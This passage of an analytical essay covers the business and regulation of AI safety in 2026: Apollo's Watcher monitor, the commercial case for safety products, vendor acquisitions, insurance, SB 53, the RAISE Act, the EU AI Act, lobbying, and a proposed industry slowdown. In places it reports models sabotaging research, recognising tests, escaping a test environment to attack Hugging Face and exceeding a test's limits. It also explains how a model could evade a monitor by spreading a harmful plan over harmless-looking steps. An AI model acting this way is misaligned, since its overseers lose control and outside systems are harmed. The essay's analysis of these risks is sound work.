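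Apollo later made Watcher free, as it announced in *Watcher is now self-serve* (2026). By December, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month for unnamed companies. That figure shows how much text the tool processes, but not how much customers pay or how many accidents it prevents.

Apollo has also kept testing models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists five that it assessed between February and July 2026, four from OpenAI and one from Meta. Apollo reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had achieved near-perfect scores on tests of sabotaging AI research, and that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had studied. Sixteen days after announcing its conversion, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It has therefore still published unwelcome findings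 and turned down an assessment since becoming a company, although we can't tell from a list of short summaries whether it has softened any findings.

Apollo began attacking the monitors that developers build for their own agents in the summer. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes pilots on Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether an agent's next action may go ahead, and on OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Apollo found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system and is working with the company to fix them.

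These pilots put Apollo in an awkward position because it is looking for faults in auto mode, which does much the same job as Watcher and competes with it. Apollo also evaluates the models of the company that makes auto mode, and Watcher has to work with that company's coding agent. Apollo might sell more of Watcher by writing a harsh report or keep a client by writing a lenient one.

Apollo published rules for conflicts of interest in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), two months before the conversion. It generally asks for market-rate pay from the organisations it works for, but never accepts pay that depends on the result. It also refuses separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps employees with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluation. These rules deal well with bribes and shareholdings, but the published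 version does not cover competition between Apollo's product and a client's.

### When selling safety makes sense

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a personal argument for the new business, *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026), on the day of the conversion. He uses "AGI" for AI that could competently run a research project that would take a human expert six months or more. He says an AGI safety product must make such systems meaningfully safer and earn a profit.

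His main condition is that the work customers pay for must be close enough to the work that reduces extreme risks. Where it isn't, he calls such products "an actively bad idea", because the need for revenue would pull staff away from more useful work. He thinks theoretical research and most AI governance work fail this condition and belong in nonprofits.

Hobbhahn also has reasons for wanting companies to do this work. The IT security market is about 5–10% the size of the IT market, and he thinks AI safety could plausibly reach a similar share, though it might be much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy. He expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and that investors would supply such sums faster than donors would. But a large market for safety tools would not by itself reduce extreme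 risks, so Hobbhahn relies on two further premises. He finds the monitoring of coding agents the most convincing example for both.

#### Whether today's methods will work on stronger systems

Hobbhahn expects AGI to come from the current approach, in which developers train large models on huge amounts of data and then use reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks. If so, much of today's safety work would carry over to AGI. He accepts that anyone who thinks safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs should reject his argument.

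Much of a coding monitor would probably carry over from one model to another. A command that deletes a database looks the same whichever model issues it. Hobbhahn also expects agents' code and their exchanges with other software to stay readable longer than their written reasoning. The software that intercepts commands and applies a company's rules should therefore need only modest changes.

Working out what an agent intends will be harder, and Apollo's own research gives reasons for doubt. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations of current models cannot show what the next generation will do, and detection will become harder as models get better at recognising oversight. Apollo's blog notes that Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September that tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading. A model that knows a monitor is scoring its actions could spread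 a harmful plan over many steps that each look harmless. The first premise therefore holds for blocking dangerous commands, but much less for catching a model that tries to avoid detection.

#### Whether customers' problems resemble the dangerous ones

Companies that use coding agents want them to stay within their instructions and keep passwords secret. A rogue agent would often have to break the same rules. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, first had to escape from a test environment. Hobbhahn similarly argues that access controls, which companies install to stop malicious people, can also restrain a misaligned model.

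But customers mostly encounter careless agents, which don't try to hide their mistakes. Customers also dislike interruptions. Apollo cites a 2025 finding by the security company Snyk that 80% of developers bypass their organisation's AI code security policies, and it designed Watcher to interrupt only when necessary.

Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 harmless actions a day. On a strict setting, it catches 90% of sabotage attempts but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, so staff must deal with 1,000 false alarms. On a looser setting, it catches 60% of attempts and causes 100 false alarms. A software team that typically loses an afternoon's work to an accident would sensibly choose the looser setting. A frontier developer worried about a model stealing its own weights might choose the strict setting and hire people to review the alarms. If most customers are software teams, most of the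 feedback will help the vendor improve the looser setting.

One product could still serve both ordinary businesses and frontier developers. In July, Apollo tested how well 16 language models could score the severity of agents' behaviour from 1 to 10, and each customer can choose its own cutoff on such a scale. The pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest that skills useful to ordinary businesses can help frontier developers. But in October Apollo said it would move away from attacking developers' monitors from outside and focus on embedded evaluations, which an ordinary software team would not buy.

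Hobbhahn wrote in January that nobody had yet verified his case for monitoring in practice. Watcher's growth since then suggests there is demand for the product. There is less evidence that what Apollo learns from its users helps it catch a deceptive model.

### Customers, donors and the direction of the work

Kat Woods, who runs a career advice service for people interested in AI safety, advises founders to try a nonprofit first. Woods thinks donors distort an organisation's aims only slightly, because most of them also want to improve the world, while customers distort those aims much more, because they usually want immediate improvements to their own lives. On this view, more money only helps an organisation pursue the wrong aims faster. Woods makes an exception for expensive projects that the few large donors have turned down.

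Hobbhahn agrees about the danger, which he calls "getting pulled sideways". A vendor might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, then find that developers pay more for capability tests or environments for training models. Or it might find too few developers to support a business, and turn to companies whose problems have little to do with frontier AI. He also worries about his own reasoning, because it is usually possible to argue that more revenue now will help safety later.

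He still prefers companies led by people who care about extreme risks, because he thinks firms interested only in profit would wait for a disaster before responding. This is a good reason for such people to found companies, but their concern no longer protects a company once they leave or the rest of the board outvotes them.

BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety and helps some of them start companies, makes a broader case for startups. Researchers can spend years persuading grantmakers that their work matters even if nobody uses it, while a company soon learns whether anyone wants its product. Companies can also raise far more money. Venture capitalists invested an estimated $190 billion in AI in 2025. One startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year.

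BlueDot also compares AI with card payments, which pass through several companies. Each can check for fraud, so it would make little sense to leave all the checks to the bank. Safety companies could add similar checks between an AI developer and the final user. And once a safety tool is on sale, a government can require companies to use it. This is BlueDot's best argument, because lawmakers are reluctant to require something that nobody knows how to supply. But BlueDot is an interested party, and one of the essay's two authors is building an AI safety company.

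Revenue is a poor guide to how well a tool prevents rare disasters. A bank can tell whether a monitor stops its chatbot from leaking account details, but not whether the monitor would catch a deceptive model if the bank has never knowingly used one. A useless safeguard against a catastrophe can sell as well as a good one until the catastrophe happens. Woods's warning is therefore most convincing for extreme risks, while BlueDot's argument is more convincing for everyday faults. Watcher is a weak test of either argument because many of its users pay nothing.

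One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay advised founders of AI safety startups to sell whatever customers want first, then return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. Many successful startups do change direction, but this plan works only if the founders still control the company by then and still want to spend the money on safety.

#### Safer tools and faster adoption

Other critics worry about what happens if safety tools succeed. One commenter on the essay, who was also considering building safety monitors, asked whether they would just make AI reliable enough for business. Companies would then use more AI, its developers would earn more, and investors would fund stronger models. Apollo gave this worry some support when it launched Watcher. *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for an organisation that moves from one agent to hundreds. A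 tool that removes this bottleneck lets the organisation run more agents.

Hobbhahn replied that faster coding outside the AI developers would do very little harm. He also thought his monitors were unlikely to advance the frontier much compared with the work of the hundreds of people at those developers who do that full time. The commenter answered that reliable agents would still make it more profitable to build AI models. Hobbhahn's reply does not really address this point. Still, a single small vendor probably has almost no effect on developers' revenue, though a large industry of them could have more.

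Another commenter saw the same effect as an advantage and called it a negative alignment tax (called the negative safety tax in the first section). On this view, companies will invest in safety without outside pressure, and skilled people and capital will follow.

Both commenters could be right about the mechanism, and the overall effect on risk would then depend on how much safer the monitor makes each agent and how many more agents its owner runs. If a monitor halves each agent's chance of causing a serious accident but its owner runs three times as many agents, the expected number of accidents rises by half. If the owner runs only 50% more agents, the expected number falls by a quarter. This calculation omits the harder question of how much the extra revenue would speed up the development of more dangerous models.

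### Other vendors and what they sell

Hobbhahn names several companies he thinks are already building AGI safety products. Goodfire makes interpretability tools, which help researchers see what happens inside a model. Irregular builds tests and products that combine AI with computer security, and Gray Swan works somewhere between security and red-teaming.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate safety from better performance. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs. This could reveal a dangerous tendency early enough to correct it. It could also help OpenAI train a more capable model, and it lets Goodfire test its product at one of the world's largest AI developers.

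Security is probably an easier business, because companies already budget for it. White Circle, which checks the inputs and outputs of its customers' AI models, raised $11 million in May 2026. Its customers include two large digital banks and the app-building company Lovable, and it has handled more than a billion requests. White Circle advertises that it can block malicious instructions and catch leaked data. It also advertises that it can detect when users are getting frustrated, which is useful to a business but has little to do with extreme risk.

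White Circle's investors include individual employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company says its data helps customers choose between models, so some of these investors may have a stake in that choice. A customer comparing models would want to know this, though it doesn't show that White Circle's results are biased.

Donors can sometimes provide as much money as investors at this early stage. In August 2026 former Google researchers launched Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to combine human and AI judgement to oversee models. It had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. Together, these sums are almost as much as White Circle raised. Hobbhahn's argument about capital applies more to later stages, when an organisation needs tens of millions of dollars for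 computing power.

#### Insurance

The AI Underwriting Company, another of Hobbhahn's examples, creates standards and insurance for frontier AI risks. A standard specifies which safeguards a company needs, and an insurer can charge less to a company that has them.

A hypothetical business has a 2% chance each year that its AI agents will cause a $5 million loss, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. If meeting a safety standard halves that chance, the expected loss falls to $50,000, and the insurer can lower the premium by up to $50,000 a year. The business then has a reason to adopt any safeguards that cost less than it saves, even if its managers know little about AI. The insurer also has a reason to keep the standard strict, because it pays the claims if the safeguards fail.

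AI is harder to insure than cars because thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from many of them at once. Insurance prices reflect harm to other people only if a court could make the insured business pay for it. Without strong liability law, insurance therefore mostly encourages businesses to prevent their own losses.

### When larger companies buy the vendors

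Successful startups are often sold to larger companies. Infosecurity's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) reported several such deals in February alone. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) and Dina's *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* (2026) describe later deals.

| Vendor | Buyer and date of announcement (2026) | What the buyer planned |
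|---|---|---|
| Cyata | Check Point, February | Help customers control AI agents while adopting AI quickly |
| Acuvity | Proofpoint, February | Give customers more oversight of agents at work |
| Koi | Palo Alto Networks, February | Extend its AI security product to agents on users' devices |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, March | Build safety tests into its platform for business agents |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, August | Add security and compliance to its AI development platform |
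| Haize Labs | Beacon, September | Use its red-teaming and monitoring at 45 software companies |

OpenAI's deal to buy Promptfoo raises the clearest problem of independence. Two engineers founded Promptfoo in July 2024, and more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies came to use its tools, according to Infosecurity's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026). It had raised $23 million, and investors valued it at about $85.5 million in 2025. Developers used its tools to compare models from different companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). After the deal, OpenAI would own tools used to compare its models with its competitors'.

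OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo's existing tools open source. Anyone can therefore inspect the tests or write new ones, which protects users better than a promise of neutrality would. But OpenAI will decide what Promptfoo's staff work on next, and it has little commercial reason to ask them for a test that its own models fail and its rivals' models pass. The purchase could still improve safety if the tests come with OpenAI's platform, because they would then reach businesses that would never have bought a separate tool.

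Anthropic bought Opaque Systems in October. Opaque's technology lets AI systems use sensitive data while the hardware protects it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Independence matters less for a company that protects data than for one that grades models, though customers who wanted protection from their AI supplier as well as from hackers may disagree.

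The security companies in the table don't depend on the success of one AI model, so their new teams may be freer to criticise any developer. But they sell mainly to businesses worried about leaks and attacks, and will probably direct the teams' work toward those problems. Beacon's plan for Haize Labs also points toward everyday business software. This is close to one of Hobbhahn's examples of a company being drawn away from its original work, though the vendors may have become more useful to their customers.

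Apollo could receive an offer too. Its rule against taking investments from companies it evaluates suggests it would refuse to sell itself to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the rule is only company policy, and nothing in Apollo's announcement indicates that a mission director could stop the other directors from changing it.

### Governments as customers

Governments could pay for the protection that private customers undervalue, because they answer to the people whom an AI disaster would harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have reason to want tests for dangers that a bank would not pay to investigate. Apollo has noticed this opportunity, and in May it announced an office in Washington, D.C., that will work partly on what scheming and loss of control mean for government procurement.

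Government money can also reach vendors as grants or investments. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers up to £1 million per research project, as well as £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The fund also offers venture capital to alignment startups. Its backers include Anthropic, which could benefit from the results.

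The fund is large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private donor, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. But the fund is about a ninth of what Flapping Airplanes raised in one round. A grant also pays for research that may or may not produce a usable tool, whereas a government that buys a test can specify the danger it wants to investigate and demand an answer. The British government saw faster AI adoption as a reason to fund the work, saying that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adoption, but Hobbhahn's critics see faster adoption as a danger.

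The AI Security Institute also tests models itself, with mixed effects on developers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex even though the institute had found a universal jailbreak in it. On 3 August 2026, the institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test that began on 25 July. OpenAI later committed to clearer incident-reporting procedures and to working with government institutes, evaluators and other developers on safer ways to run dangerous tests.

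OpenAI had a reason to fix that problem, because an accident during someone else's test could damage its reputation, but it would have lost much more by delaying GPT-5.3-Codex. A government can pay for a better test, but the test result alone does not give it the power to stop a launch.

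## Laws that bind every competitor

A law can give a government that power, and it can also take away what a company gains by being careless. In the worked example, where a disaster cost each firm 100, a firm gained at most 28 by choosing speed over safety. A fine with an expected cost above 28 would make the safe method the better choice whatever the rival did, even if customers didn't reward caution. If regulators caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed 56.

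This is the economic case for a legal minimum that every competitor has to meet. It works only for companies the law covers and duties that somebody can check. If the law requires less than careful companies already do, those companies can still lose business to rivals that do only the minimum.

### Three laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 because he thought it was too burdensome. He signed a narrower one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models*). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses the same two thresholds (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

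The EU's AI Act is broader. It imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and also requires providers of the most advanced models to address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
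| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, send the state risk assessments | Much the same, plus registration with a state office | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data; for the most advanced models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | Duty applies to the most advanced models |
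| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Neither state law depends on where a company is headquartered. RAISE applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and California will probably apply its law to anyone selling there.

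The fines differ greatly in size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company earning what OpenAI did that quarter would be roughly $800 million. A company could violate the state laws several times at once, but it would take a great many violations to change a decision about a major launch.

#### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some covered developers' security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself,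 but it has limited staff for this work (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

New York cannot enforce its law until January, but its attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust will oversee developers. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

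California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

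Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Complying could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. If he wins, general laws against endangering the public may deter carelessness more than SB 53 does.

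### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that the bill would formalise what the company and other developers already did, and that without such a law companies might put growth ahead of safety and transparency (Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). In a newspaper article that June, Amodei had similarly argued that companies' incentive to disclose risks might change as their models became more powerful, as summarised in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

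SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework. But according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the developer can change the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company could launch a model under looser rules and explain them a month later. This is still an improvement on 2025, when Anthropic could withdraw a promise without listing the change in its main version history.

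The law covers even less of Anthropic's policy than this suggests. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so the law had never required Anthropic to keep the promise to pause that it dropped in February.

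Companies that can be fined for breaking rules they write themselves can be expected to write weaker rules. Each promise carries a legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will recommend promising less. An independent audit would not help much, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document written to be easy to follow.

Gallagher wants someone other than the developers to write the standards, as an independent board does for American accounting. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, whom she quotes for the opposing view, considers SB 53's lack of detail a strength because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to choose the best methods. He is probably right about detailed technical rules, but a law could require safeguards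 against certain dangers without specifying how to build them.

The EU has gone further in this direction by requiring developers to address large-scale risks, whatever their own policies promise. The voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both still have to obey the AI Act.

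American states are adding outside checks more slowly. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. But lawmakers then brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from the start of 2027.

### Companies as lobbyists

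Developers also compete to shape the law. OpenAI warned California's lawmakers that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to an environmental law that critics blame for the state's housing shortage. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supports the California and New York laws (Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026)).

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over the issue in the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results:

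| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Main known donors | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

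OpenAI and Anthropic both say these groups are independent of them. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* examined the records and found that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million Public First's political arm had raised by then.

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In its best-known victory, it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary, even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat with Public First's help.

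Some opponents of regulation seem to have lost enthusiasm during the year. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Anthropic's donations don't deserve all the credit, because by then the public was worried about AI and several models had attacked real systems.

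A company that already meets a standard has a commercial reason to make it law, since its rivals will bear most of the cost of catching up. Such laws could make a race to the top permanent. But Anthropic says SB 53 mostly formalised existing practice, so its support for the bill is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety. Its position on rules that would restrict Anthropic itself is more informative.

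### The bill Anthropic proposed

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It went to committee the same day. On 16 October, Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

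The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* show how the two differ:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a dangerous model | The commerce secretary, by an order the developer can then challenge | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the government; developers may pay them |
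| Content of safety frameworks | Government sets minimum requirements | Government has almost no power to set rules |
| State laws | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Blocks these and, according to critics, some state powers to halt a model |

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would last up to 45 days at first, and violating it could cost $10 million a day. The bill's ordinary fines are up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored a duty for a year could therefore owe $365 million, which is much closer to a fine that would matter to a frontier developer.

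Anthropic's draft would allow the government to act only against an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critics attacked this threshold, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency threshold is about the same, and Anthropic took its figures from California law. The more important difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before acting. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft might make it harder than it is now for a court to stop a dangerous model.

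Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information. He also understood why someone who took safety seriously might limit the president's power to shut down a model. Anthropic had particular reason to fear abuse of that power after the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June ban on its models.

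That defence does not cover the evaluators. If they don't need licences, Bullock expects them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. New York's vehicle inspectors did much the same when they had more competitors nearby. Anthropic could have kept the courts as a check on the president and still required licences.

The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own June proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that any override of state law should be "surgical". On 18 October Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, conceded that the draft's wording on state law was too imprecise and promised to revise it. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said the company was considering how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.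 He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's use inside a company, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

#### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, Amodei proposed stronger rules in the second part of his essay on pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises the five principles:

1. Developers must assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally.
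2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
5. Developers must meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fourth principle is a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. It would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The difference gives some idea of how much further a company is willing to go if its competitors must do the same.

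These principles would burden Anthropic more than its October draft would, because they would slow the research its lead depends on. They are still an outline, and the draft bill shows how much can change when a company turns its principles into legal text. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks even the full list is too weak and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that a law may be more likely once Democrats control Congress in January, but that President Trump can veto it. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A federal law could therefore raise minimum standards nationwide or replace the state laws with something weaker, depending on what Congress accepts in exchange for overriding them.

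### Whether the leaders want rules that hurt their rivals

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar complaint about Amodei's essay in November, saying that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and keep everyone else out.

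Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, makes a more careful version of this objection. He told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums and have little to protect them from cheaper competitors, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He warned against letting them form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers are asking for a slowdown just as Chinese models undercut their prices. She thinks their motives are partly safety and partly "commercial anxiety".

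The usual reply is that the laws exempt small companies. Startups probably fall outside RAISE, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and neither state requires a developer with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework. The proposed federal rules also target large companies. Anthropic's June framework would apply to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its research spending exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). FRONTIER would reserve its licensed evaluators for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

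Sacks objected in October that Anthropic's draft set the bar too low and would harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). The objection has some merit over the longer term, since one projection that Mondaq cites has the number of models above 10²⁶ operations rising from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. A developer below the revenue threshold would still have lighter duties, such as a basic report on each new model. FRONTIER would let officials raise its thresholds, and California reviews its definitions every year.

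A revenue threshold can also exempt companies that ought to be covered. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product could train a dangerous model without having to publish a framework in California or New York. FRONTIER's higher tiers would also exclude it, because they require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's proposal is better on this point because it would cover a company that meets either the revenue or the spending threshold.

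Evidence about the cost of compliance is limited and comes mostly from interested parties. An analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called SB 53 a "compliance minefield". Anthropic said developers were already doing most of what it requires. Anthropic is probably right about the largest companies, since a framework, a report on each model and a few notices to the state cost very little compared with a training run. A newcomer would have to build the same systems from scratch.

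The capture objection is therefore weak against SB 53 and RAISE, but it may be stronger against future rules. A duty to monitor how people use a model would be easy for OpenAI, which runs its models on its own computers, and nearly impossible for a developer whose users download the weights. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so a rule against releasing such models could prevent real harm. The same rule could remove the leading companies' cheapest competitors, so a company's motives don't show whether the rule is a good one.

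Von Thun does not oppose regulation. He considers the EU's duties for advanced models a better approach because the leading developers were not the only ones with a say in them. His institute is also defending another California disclosure law, which covers training data, against a challenge by xAI.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

A Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently large model in New York falls under RAISE just as OpenAI does. But the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property there, and an open-weight model can reach American users without its developer selling them anything.

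How much this weakens the floor depends on what the law requires. A developer that escapes SB 53 avoids some paperwork, which hardly helps it win customers. Escaping a compulsory delay would help it much more. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of that lead. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading closed ones. If so, the wait could use up most of that gap.

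These are upper limits. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could still sell the new model during the wait, and its researchers could keep working with older ones. Some foreign developers may also do safety work for their own reasons. ByteDance, for instance, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable models. But a rule strict enough to slow American developers substantially would give developers it doesn't cover the advantage the law was supposed to remove.

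The EU has more power over foreign developers than an American state does, because it can restrict a model's access to the whole European market, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A Chinese company that wants European business customers therefore has good reason to comply. But no regulator can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

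## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for a law. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said within days of each other that AI development should slow down.

A similar appeal failed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. As Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause would have been of little use then anyway, because the models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk now, because researchers can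 learn what can go wrong by studying current models.

### What changed their minds

Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which supports his claim that progress has sped up.

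Anthropic had discussed a slowdown before the summer. In an essay that Felstead analysed in June, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would only change which company led. A joint pause would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what starts and ends it.

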